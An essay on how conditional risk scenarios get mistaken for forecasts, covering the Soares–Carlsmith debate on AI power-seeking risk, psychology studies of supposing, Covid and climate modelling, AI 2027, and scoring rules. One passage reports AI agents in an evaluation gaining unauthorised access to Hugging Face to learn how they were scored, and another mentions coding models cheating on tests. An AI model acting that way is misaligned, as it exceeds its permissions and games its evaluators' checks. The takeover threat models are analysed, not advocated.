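Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between those figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the form of the argument.

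The resemblance in numbers proves little by itself, since a careful person could also arrive at 5%. Soares's better argument is that if the first few stages someone named in advance come true, that person's reasons for naming them were probably at least partly right. A single underlying cause may also make all the stages likely. For both reasons, later conditional probabilities should get close to 100%, until splitting the remaining claim into more steps hardly lowers the overall probability.

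Soares found some of the same problem in his own numbers. For the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version he quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he too had failed to update enough, and said his real estimate was higher than either figure. His two figures differ by only 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith are more than 60 points apart on both versions, so most of their disagreement must be about AI rather than the number of steps.

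Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a list of ways humanity might be fine. Soares replied that this didn't help, because any one of those ways was enough, so adding more of them raises the probability of survival just as adding requirements for catastrophe lowers the probability of catastrophe. He suggested listing the requirements for survival instead. For example, someone might say that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which together give it only a 22.5% chance of surviving.

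Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival needs all three. If alignment is easy, for example, people might solve it in under 20 years, or without a very competent research culture. Requiring all three repeats the error of treating optional stages as necessary, this time in an argument for pessimism. He thought his own premises were harder to avoid, since almost any story of an AI takeover includes capable systems, great damage and disempowerment. He could imagine a takeover without strong incentives, or one in which alignment was easy but people failed anyway, but he didn't think such cases made up close to half of the risk.

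Carlsmith answers more generally that some claims do require many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and that lightning will then strike you while a shark is eating you, multiplying the probabilities correctly gives a tiny number. The skill lies in dividing a claim so that the steps show how much has to go right, and in identifying any cause they share. Carlsmith suggests that in Silver's case, the premise to estimate was whether Trump was a really effective campaigner. The model of strong and weak candidates estimates that premise, and it gives 13% without any extreme probabilities.

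Carlsmith suggested that fast AI progress or widespread incompetence might connect several of his premises. But he saw no reason why powerful AI arriving early should make alignment intrinsically harder. Those two might be linked mainly through the credibility of the people who predict them. If Yudkowsky and his colleagues turned out to be right about several surprising things, that would be a reason to trust them on the rest.

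Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about what follows from supposing $1 trillion of damage. Soares expects few AI systems to be powerful enough to cause that much damage but too weak to kill everyone, so reaching this stage would make total disempowerment very likely. He also expects society to waste any warning it gets, as he thinks it did after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith was sympathetic to the first point and considering a higher probability for his fifth premise. But he thought that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people could provoke research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres. The damage would be evidence that AI systems are very powerful, but it would also badly frighten people, and an estimate for the fifth premise has to account for both.

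In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising his probability for the fifth premise from 40% to 80% would have been enough on its own.

### The early premises in late 2026

The first two premises now look much more likely than they did in 2021. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that public models can complete some tasks that take people up to 27 hours. Companies sell models that plan and carry out long tasks, and Anthropic's securities filing that month showed revenue of $17 billion in a single quarter. It is still debatable whether any current system fully meets Carlsmith's definition, particularly the requirement that it understand what power over humans would bring. But 65% is now too low for building such systems by 2070, and 80% is probably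 too low for the incentives to build them.

If both premises are certain and the other four figures stay the same, the total rises to

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

But the other figures need to be reconsidered too. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise covered every date up to 2070 on which APS systems might become feasible, and he noted that 50 years is a long time in which to make progress on controlling an AI's objectives. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, people will have had much less time. Soares also said he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070. But researchers can now experiment on systems much closer to the ones Carlsmith had in mind, which may help them find solutions. The probability of the third premise could reasonably move either way, and updating only the first two would repeat the mistake that Yudkowsky attributed to Silver.

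Evidence on the later premises is also changing. AI Impacts' *A review of the empirical evidence for existential risk from AI*, by Rose Hadshar, found a strong theoretical case for power-seeking but no clear examples in real systems. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The agents gained unauthorised access, which is at least a modest form of power-seeking, but they caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage.

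### Experiments on supposing and learning

Psychologists have tested whether people update as much when they suppose something as when they learn it. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked Princeton students about states that either candidate might have won in the 1992 presidential election. One group of 20 saw on a website that Bill Clinton had won or lost one state, then estimated the probability of the same result in a second state. Another 20 supposed the first result, and a control group of 20 was told nothing about the first state.

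The control group's average answer was 51%. Students who supposed the first result averaged 53%, a difference that could easily be chance, while those who learned it averaged 64%. The learners' answers were also more accurate. On a scoring rule where lower is better, the learners scored 0.18 and the supposers scored 0.25, the same as if they had answered 50% every time.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the supposers suffered from a "deficit of imagination". They compare the task to predicting what you would believe if you discovered lions roaming your neighbourhood. It is hard to foresee everything you would then rethink, even though the premise is easy to state.

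Supposing didn't always make people too cautious. In two earlier experiments, each with 40 students, participants looked briefly at decks of cards showing a dog or a duck with a green or yellow square. They then drew a card and estimated one feature given the other. Those who saw half of the card were off by an average of 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 13 in the second, while those who only supposed what it showed were off by 16 and 21. The students who only supposed gave more extreme answers than the others in the first experiment and less extreme answers in the second. All three experiments show that supposing is less accurate, but only the election experiment shows that people moved too little.

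A larger study supports the idea that people adjust their probabilities too little. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, recruited 450 people in Britain for a standard task with two bags of blue and orange balls. Participants knew how many balls of each colour were in each bag. A computer chose a bag at random and drew a ball from it, and participants estimated the probability that it came from each bag. One group saw the ball first. Another group said what they would estimate if the ball were a given colour, such as blue, and a third answered for both colours before seeing it.

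People who saw the ball missed the correct answer by an average of 7.2 percentage points. The average error was about 4 points (over 50%) larger among those who considered one imagined colour, and 2.4 points larger among those who considered both.

Aina and colleagues scored how strongly people responded to the ball, with 1 for a perfect reasoner and 0 for someone who ignores the evidence. The score was 0.76 for people who saw the ball and 0.63 for those who imagined one colour. If one bag is 70% blue and the other 30% blue, a blue ball should raise the probability of the bluer bag from 50% to 70%. Someone with a score of 0.76 would raise it only to about 66%, and someone with a score of 0.63 to about 63%.

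Thinking about both colours removed the extra error when a blue ball was as strong evidence for one bag as an orange ball was for the other, but it didn't help when one colour was more informative. This is discouraging for risk analysts, whose evidence is seldom so evenly balanced. If at least one developer keeps testing, we learn little because we expected it, but if all of them stop, we learn a lot. The extra error from imagining a single colour also grew with the strength of the evidence, which is a bad sign for reasoning from surprising premises. People who imagined one colour didn't improve with practice either, and their error rose slightly over the ten rounds.

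Only one of the 38 economists whom Aina and colleagues asked beforehand correctly predicted that people who considered both colours in advance would do worse than those who saw the ball. Of the 38, 61% expected the two groups to do equally well, and 37% expected those who considered both colours to do better.

None of these experiments involved a long chain of premises, a very unlikely premise or experts working in their own field. They make Yudkowsky's psychological claim more plausible, but they don't show that multiplying the probabilities of stages usually gives too low a result. If people update too little, the result will be too low when each step makes the next more likely, as with Trump, and too high when an early step makes a later one less likely. For example, someone who can't vividly imagine governments' alarm after a trillion-dollar AI disaster may underestimate how hard they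 would try to prevent a worse one.

### Diagnostic dilution

People can also make the opposite mistake of throwing away information in a premise. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* describes this as replacing a premise with a weaker one that follows from it, then drawing a conclusion that only the weaker premise supports. In its opening joke, someone reasons that a new acquaintance probably has more than a million children, because the number of children can be stored in 32 bits and almost all numbers that can be are above a million. In a more realistic example, Bob is a vet, so he can prescribe medicines. People who can prescribe medicines can usually prescribe the diabetes drug Ozempic, but it doesn't follow that Bob can.

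In the pause example, an analyst who knew that alignment was hard would make the same mistake by quoting the 21% risk given a pause instead of the 30% risk given both a pause and hard alignment.

The essayist accuses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of making this mistake in *The Problem*, a summary of its case for AI risk. In the essay's simplified version of the argument, an AI that can build football stadiums on its own must pursue goals, since it has to negotiate with planners and deal with unreliable suppliers. Systems that pursue goals often try to eliminate agents that threaten them, so the stadium builder probably will too. The essayist objects that the claim about eliminating threats concerns goal-pursuing systems in general, and that nothing about building a stadium, which does involve negotiating, implies a need to eliminate people.

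Several readers disagreed. One said that the joke about children works only because it treats every 32-bit number as equally likely, whereas most numbers stored on computers are small. The essayist answered that knowing we are counting children is a better guide than even an improved guess about stored numbers. That answer is right whatever the details of the joke.

Another reader worked out when the mistake can make a large difference. Let K be the specific premise that someone knows, and W the weaker premise that follows from it. Every case of K is also a case of W, so

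P(not-E given W) ≥ P(K given W) × P(not-E given K).

Suppose that E is 95% likely given W but only 10% likely given K. Then P(K given W) can be at most 0.05/0.90, or about 5.6%. In the reader's example, someone reports a tiger in the garden, and the official who takes the call passes it on as "a feline". This is a disaster only because tigers make up a tiny share of the felines that people report. The reader argued that AI systems that carry out long, complicated tasks aren't rare among systems that pursue goals, since such AI systems are the standard example. The essayist replied that systems that do any particular task, such as building stadiums, are still a tiny part of that class.

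The inequality is correct, but it can't settle the dispute because nobody knows how to count possible AI systems. MIRI's defenders still need a reason to think that useful AI systems resemble goal-pursuing systems in general, and the essayist needs a reason to think that the useful ones are unusual.

Other readers thought stadiums were too easy an example, because people already know how to build them and can check the result, which isn't true of eliminating all diseases. One added that an AI trying to maximise a stadium's income indefinitely might benefit from taking over the economy. The essayist thought that curing diseases differed from building stadiums only in degree, and complained that the reply about income had added a goal to the premise. The original premise was only that the AI completes a task, and the question at issue is what it wants.

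The essayist accepts that the conclusion might be true for reasons the argument leaves out. For example, an AI that has to work while under attack may need to eliminate threats, or capable systems may pick up habits common to goal-pursuing agents even when their tasks don't require those habits. The essayist doubted the second possibility, partly because coding models that seemed eager to pass tests, and sometimes cheated on them, didn't try other strategies, such as persuading users to set easier tasks. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened that argument, because the agents that carried it out went far beyond their assigned task to find out how it was scored.

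## Why are conditional scenarios taken for forecasts?

People take scenarios for forecasts partly because imagining an event makes it seem more likely, and partly because others tend to drop the premise when they repeat the probability. Zhao and colleagues found that students who only supposed an election result changed their other beliefs too little. Supposing something can also leave people too confident in it.

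### Imagining an event

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which explaining or imagining a possibility made people more confident that it was true. In an early example from 1977, Lee Ross and three colleagues gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and had them explain why a patient might later have done something in particular, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. The participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but explaining it still made them think it more likely.

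Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, found that imagining an event can make people think it more likely, even if they don't explain it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups made similar predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined event answered no differently from those who only imagined it.

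Carroll thought the event seemed more likely because it had become easier to imagine. Koehler proposes that people temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and check how well it fits what they know. This changes how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they judge the evidence, all in ways that work against the alternatives. If Koehler is right, any task that involves treating a hypothesis as true will raise confidence in it.

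Conditional risk analysis is a task of this kind, so someone who spends months working out how humans would lose control if all leading developers dropped safety testing may overestimate the probability of both the premise and the outcome. The experiments don't show this directly, because their participants were mostly students who spent a few minutes on events they had no professional reason to understand. But the effect can last, since people in one study were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining why it might be true.

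Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, measured the effect and tested a remedy. In the spring of 1993 they gave 115 baseball fans information about the seven teams in one division of the National League. Some fans then explained how the Montreal Expos might have come first, and some of these went on to explain a victory by another team. All of them estimated the probability that the Expos would win the division:

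| What the fans explained first | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| An Expos victory | 68.6% |
| An Expos victory, then a Cardinals victory | 45.3% |
| An Expos victory, then a Cubs victory | 51.4% |
| An Expos victory, then one by a team of their choice | 45.1% |
| An Expos victory, then a Marlins victory | 64.5% |

Explaining why the Expos might win raised people's estimates of the probability of that outcome by almost 23 percentage points. Also explaining how a plausible rival might win removed most or all of the increase, but explaining a victory by the Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win, barely reduced it. Comparing a detailed catastrophe with a far-fetched happy ending will therefore probably do little to correct an analyst's estimate of the catastrophe's probability.

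The second story doesn't have to be the opposite of the first. In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, with 548 students, explaining both a narrow and a convincing win for the same football team removed the bias towards that team. They conclude that a second plausible explanation makes people realise the result is less predictable than they thought, so they start considering other possibilities.

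Removing the bias didn't necessarily make the estimates accurate. The fans who explained nothing expected the Philadelphia Phillies to finish slightly higher than the Expos. If the Phillies also deserved about 46%, the other five teams had only 8% between them, though the fans considered four of those teams fairly plausible winners. Considering an alternative brought people back to what they would have said anyway, and that was probably too high. (The Phillies won.)

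### When a detailed story seems likelier than its ending

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested forecasters as well as students. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations.

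The average answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. But every future with both events includes a suspension, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Tversky and Kahneman published the result in 1983 as an example of what they called the conjunction fallacy.

In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and harder to judge how likely both are to happen. They suggested that the conditional estimate, which is higher, raises people's estimate of how likely both are.

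They also checked whether people were misreading "and" as "given". They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second percentage can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students said it was. Those students' estimates of the second percentage averaged 45%. A separate group estimated the percentage of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, and their average was 59%. So the students who made the error weren't just answering the conditional question, though it may have influenced them.

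The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made the best-known criticism of these results. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, examines his argument that such errors can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that asking about frequencies reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. When they asked students how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% still made the error. Counting futures is also less natural than counting men, though an analyst can ask people to imagine 1,000 futures.

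Another objection, particularly to the Istanbul experiment, is that the two groups contained different people, so no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers. Poland was under martial law at the time, and the mention of it may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first had overlooked. If so, the first group's 0.14% was too low, and the second group's answer may have been reasonable. The experiment can't show whether the first group overlooked a danger or the second group exaggerated it.

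A good scenario can therefore justifiably raise someone's probability for an outcome by revealing a route they hadn't considered. But adding details can only make the scenario itself less probable, even if they make it more convincing.

### Imperial College's estimate of Covid-19 deaths

In March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures against it and nobody changed their behaviour (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*).

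The British figure is easy to check roughly. The researchers assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, which in their model meant that 81% of the population would eventually catch the disease. They also assumed that 0.9% of those infected would die. For a population of about 65 million, this gives 65 million × 0.81 × 0.009, or about 470,000 deaths. Their detailed simulation gave a slightly higher number. It left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would cause, so in that respect it was optimistic.

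The researchers called their premise, the absence of control measures and spontaneous changes in behaviour, "unlikely", and wrote elsewhere that people would very probably change their behaviour even if governments did nothing. But they put "unlikely" in brackets at the start of a long paragraph and gave the death tolls at the end, where they described the epidemic only as "unmitigated".

Some journalists kept the premise, as when BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) reported that the outbreak could cause more than half a million British deaths "with no mitigating measures at all". CleanTechnica's headline, *Imperial College Epidemiologists Report Forecasts Up To 2.2 Million COVID-19 Deaths*, dropped it and presented the estimate as a forecast. The article itself used a different premise, warning that deaths could reach these levels "unless drastic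 measures are taken immediately", which suggests that moderate measures would make no difference. But Ferguson and colleagues estimated that isolating cases, quarantining their households and protecting older people might halve the deaths.

The opposite reaction was to dismiss the numbers because the premise was unrealistic. Reason quoted the researchers' wording and concluded that the death tolls "were never plausible". This is a fair criticism of anyone who presented them as forecasts, but not of the estimate itself, which was about what would happen without any response.

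The estimate was useful in March 2020, when ministers were deciding how much to do and needed to compare each option with doing nothing. They also needed a figure for the policy they were already following. BusinessLIVE reported that the government's previous plan, which isolated suspected cases but didn't restrict wider social life, could have led to 250,000 deaths. That figure was much closer to a forecast, and it was alarming enough without the larger estimate for doing nothing.

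But a frightening scenario doesn't guarantee action. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of people would be infected in the "reasonable worst case scenario", but they wasted February 2020. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the Inquiry also found that ministers didn't understand the difference between forecasts and scenario modelling. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, told the Inquiry that the scenarios "were not meant to be predictions".

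The Inquiry then ran into similar trouble when it cited modelling that suggested locking down a week earlier could have saved 23,000 lives. Critics replied that the modelling was a scenario exercise to inform policy and couldn't support a firm historical conclusion. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Connah, 2026), an official replying for the Inquiry acknowledges that Britain's statistics regulator thought the Inquiry had conveyed too much certainty about modelling results, and notes that the regulator wasn't questioning the Inquiry's conclusions about the timing of lockdowns.

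### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

Climate scientists have argued about this for longer. Around 2010, researchers prepared four standard pathways for greenhouse gases so that different teams could run their climate models on the same inputs. In the highest, RCP8.5, the gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. Average temperatures would rise more than 4°C above pre-industrial levels.

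RCP8.5 assumes that governments adopt no new policies to limit climate change, the world's population reaches about 12 billion, technology improves slowly, and people burn far more coal. The researchers who prepared RCP8.5 and the three other pathways warned that these weren't forecasts and gave them no probabilities. RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, but that percentile doesn't measure how likely it was.

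Many scientists and journalists nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as though the world were heading there. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed the pathway, had made this easier by describing it as a relatively conservative business-as-usual case. It was also the only one of the four pathways whose developers assumed no climate policy, so readers could easily mistake it for the only possible future without such policy, and then for a forecast.

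In a 2020 *Nature* article, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged researchers to stop presenting the emissions pathway RCP8.5 as the likely outcome and to include scenarios closer to current policies. They pointed out that RCP8.5 would require coal use to increase fivefold by the end of the century, which would take more coal than is recoverable by some estimates. They thought existing policies were more likely to lead to about 3°C of warming.

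Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway, and argued that RCP8.5 was still the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended heavily on emissions from land use, and that RCP8.5 was a poor guide to future fossil fuel emissions. Their point about fossil fuels matters more for the end of the century, because most of the pathway's later warming depends on burning large amounts of coal.

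There are better defences of using RCP8.5, and none of them requires calling it business as usual. Natural feedbacks, such as thawing soils that release carbon, could produce high concentrations of greenhouse gases even if human emissions were lower than the pathway assumes. In a model, a large change in the climate is also easier to distinguish from natural variation. Engineers designing a sea wall may want to know what would happen in an extreme case.

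Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest set of scenarios for the next international comparison of climate models. The set excludes emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, which they judge to have become implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. The new "High" scenario has lower emissions but still assumes that governments roll back some of their current policies, so it would also be a mistake to call it "business as usual".

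The change came partly from governments adopting policies that RCP8.5's premise excluded, so it doesn't show that RCP8.5 was a failed forecast. But renewable energy also became cheaper faster than the scenario's developers assumed, and critics doubt that people would ever have burned so much coal. It is hard to say how much of the change came from reducing the risk and how much from learning that it was always smaller, the same distinction Ord draws.

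### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027, this takes its systems from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company and the government keep racing against China, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down, and a small group of people stays in control.

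The authors did not reject the premises in this case. They based 2025 and 2026 on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and called this part "our forecast". They were less sure about 2027, when AI would begin to substantially accelerate AI research. They called that year's pace roughly their median guess, but thought it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, so the same progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

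The date in the title was also less certain than it looks. In a note on the scenario's website, the authors explain that their median dates for human-level AI were somewhat later, and that the story is closer to their mode, the most likely course of events. A mode can still be improbable. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and every other year less. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that it's wrong.

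A scenario's full story is much less likely to be right than the date it gives. If a scenario has ten turning points and follows a 60% likely option at each, given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The chance is this low even though changing any single choice wouldn't improve the story.

The press often treated *AI 2027* as a prediction. Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article about it was headlined "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead". That was less unfair than the headline about Imperial College, since the authors used the word "forecast" themselves and put a year in their title. Kokotajlo's median estimate was already 2028 when the scenario came out. In November 2025, he wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Some news reports treated this as a retreat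 from 2027, the year in the title, which made the change seem larger than it was.

The group also graded its predictions for 2025, estimating early in 2026 that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The story's premises about coding in 2026 have held up fairly well. The model that OpenBrain releases early that year solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, but is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating video games it hasn't played before. The prediction about coding fits METR's finding in November 2026 that models usually match or beat skilled people at coding. The prediction about long tasks may have been too cautious, at least for software, since METR also found that public models could complete some tasks that take people up to 27 hours.

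The scenario did worse on politics and markets. In it, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, but Moonshot and Alibaba were still releasing rival models that autumn. The scenario's stock market rises by 30% in 2026, but the Nasdaq fell heavily in the autumn and in early December was only about 4% higher than at the end of 2025. In the scenario, the Pentagon quietly hires OpenBrain, but the real Pentagon had openly signed contracts with several leading AI companies in 2025 and by late 2026 was fighting one of them, Anthropic, in court.

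The premises about coding therefore deserve more confidence than they did in April 2025. The ending in which AI kills almost everyone deserves a smaller increase, because it depends on what goals AI systems acquire and how governments respond to warnings, and a correct prediction about coding gives little evidence about either. A reader who has seen the early predictions come true may still find the ending more believable than the evidence warrants.

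The best defence of *AI 2027* is that its detail let readers check it. If it had said only that AI might advance quickly and become dangerous, nobody could have found its mistakes about China or the stock market. Writing in detail also required working out how one development would affect the next. These benefits don't depend on the whole story being probable.

### Separating the story from the estimate

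The simplest precaution is to put the premise and its likelihood in the sentence that people are most likely to quote. Ferguson and colleagues could have written that 510,000 people would die in the unlikely event that nobody responded to the epidemic. An editor could still have cut the qualification from a headline, but a careful reader would have found it next to the number.

The order of questions also matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked 159 students what percentage of the men were over 55 before giving them the questions about heart attacks. With that question first, 31% made the conjunction error, compared with 65% without it. An interviewer could ask an expert how likely developers are to drop safety testing before asking how likely it is that they drop it and humans lose control. Based on Hirt and Markman's results, the interviewer might also ask for a plausible account of how developers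 could drop testing without disaster.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues go further in *Dark Speculation* (2025) and propose that one group of people should write the stories and another should estimate the probabilities. They model this on an exercise that the US Treasury runs for insurers. In one example, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular day. The insurers estimate what they would lose. The question is purely conditional because they don't have to say how likely the attack is.

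Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed account of an AI catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to design a nerve agent and spread it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters, who are used to pricing rare disasters, would estimate how often such an event should occur and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine their estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result, and then write another scenario.

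The proposal is partly meant to stop people from ignoring dangers that have never happened. If a type of catastrophe occurs λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, its expected annual cost is λ × ξ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it occurs once in 1,000 years and costs $100 billion, for an expected cost of $100 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who doesn't write scenarios and notices only a fraction π of such risks. The analyst's estimate is too low by

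(1 − π) × λ × ξ,

which is $70 million a year if π is 0.3. This calculation takes the underwriters' estimates as the standard, so it can't show that those estimates are accurate. As the paper acknowledges, nothing can correct them if the catastrophe never happens.

The other purpose is to prevent panic. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriters who didn't write a story are freer to doubt it and give it a low probability. They also warn that a regulator shouldn't adopt the strictest possible rules just because someone has imagined the end of the world. Any worst-case scenario, they say, should account for how humanity would probably respond. Ferguson and colleagues had deliberately excluded that response from their highest estimate.

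Writers may favour dramatic stories or dangers they already understand, and terrorists or misaligned AI systems could learn from whatever the agency publishes. Insurers also need details, such as where a bomb explodes, to estimate the damage, but the chance of an attack on a particular corner at a particular hour is practically zero. The underwriters would have to estimate the frequency of a wider class of attacks, and someone would have to check that the classes didn't overlap before adding up their frequencies.

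People can overestimate the probability of a story even if they didn't write it. The forecasters in Istanbul had not written the one about Poland, yet they gave it more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave to the suspension of relations alone. An agency could check for this effect by asking a second group of underwriters to estimate the probability of the outcome without seeing the story, and to list the ways it might happen. If the group that saw the story gives a higher probability and the second group didn't list the story's route to the outcome, the story may have revealed a real danger. If the second group did list that route, the higher probability is more likely to come from the storytelling.

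## Can an estimate be checked when its premise may never come true?

Nobody can check a conditional forecast against events unless its premise comes true. If even one leading developer keeps testing, there is no result to compare with the invented analyst's 40% chance of losing control. There are indirect checks, but most of them test the forecaster rather than the forecast.

### Cancelled forecasts

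Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If the true probability is 40%, someone who says 20% scores worse than someone who says 40% by an average of (0.4 − 0.2)², or 0.04. But if the contest cancels forecasts whose premises fail, that expected penalty falls to 0.004 when the premise has a 10% probability and 0.0004 when it has a 1% probability, so forecasters who want a good score will spend their time on other questions.

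Forecasters get less feedback when their premises are unlikely, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its premise comes true. It takes about 40 scored forecasts to tell fairly reliably whether events that someone rates at 40% happen only 20% of the time. If every premise has a probability of 10%, the person must make about 400 forecasts to get 40 that can be scored. At 1%, they must make about 4,000. Few people will make that many separate forecasts about losing control of AI.

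A forecast can also prevent its own premise from coming true. Developers who believe the 40% estimate may keep testing because of it, so nobody finds out whether it was right. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that conditional forecasts can be correct even when people act on them. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever a forecaster says that a wave of Covid-19 is more likely than not, and that distancing always prevents the wave. A forecast of a wave then leads officials to prevent it, while a forecast of no wave lets it happen, so both are wrong. The forecaster can still correctly predict a wave without distancing and none with it. This works if the forecast affects the wave only through the officials' decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and the wave.

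Boeken and colleagues distinguish two ways for such a forecast to be correct. It is observationally correct if it gives the right probabilities for every option that people might still choose after hearing it, and counterfactually correct if it gives the right probabilities for the options they have no chance of choosing. A premise with a probability of one in a million belongs to the first group, so enough repetitions would expose a mistake about it. But if developers would never all drop testing, no number of repetitions would expose a mistake about what would happen if they did.

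### Paying for honest forecasts about rejected options

Forecasters may even have a reason to lie about an option that nobody will choose. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, recast here as a choice between two policies. The first policy succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%. The decision maker doesn't know this and picks whichever policy the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks the first policy, and the forecaster gets an average Brier score of 0.25, the worst an honest forecast can get. If the forecaster claims that the first policy has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the second, and the average score improves to about 0.19. The decision maker never discovers the lie because the first policy is never tried.

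Decision markets, in which people use conditional prices to choose a policy, have the same weakness. One remedy is to leave a small part of the decision to chance, as with Hanson's random vetoes, so that the decision maker sometimes tries the lower-rated policy. But chance alone doesn't make honesty pay. Suppose the decision maker picks the higher-rated policy 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The forecaster who lies still does better, as the middle column shows:

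| Forecast for the first policy | Always pick the higher-rated policy | Pick the other 5% of the time | Same, with weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.438 |
| 20% (false) | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.528 |

The last column uses a method that Boeken and colleagues credit to Chen and others. It divides each score by the probability of the choice that led to it, so a score from the 5% option counts 20 times as much as it otherwise would. On average, the probabilities cancel out:

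0.95 × (score for one policy)/0.95 + 0.05 × (score for the other)/0.05.

The forecaster's expected score is now the sum of the scores for both policies, however rarely the decision maker picks one of them, so lying about either policy makes the expected score worse.

Making decisions at random could work for a foundation that chooses between hundreds of small grants. It is a bad way to check forecasts about dropping safety testing, because developers would have to drop the testing at random. If they did so one time in 1,000, the contest organizers would have to multiply the score for that case by 1,000, and a forecaster who expected humans to lose control might not expect to receive the reward.

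Another solution is to pay forecasters according to how well the decision turns out. This gives them a reason to steer the decision maker towards the best option, but any set of numbers that leads to the same choice earns the same reward. Boeken and colleagues also generalise a proof by Othman and Sandholm to show that if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule can make accuracy about the rejected options a forecaster's only best strategy. A company that always keeps testing because the forecast risk of stopping is high therefore can't use scores to find out whether that forecast was too high.

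### Checking that the numbers fit together

One check works even if the premise never comes true. An analyst can estimate P(H), P(E given H), P(E given not-H) and P(E) separately, then see whether the four numbers satisfy the law of total probability.

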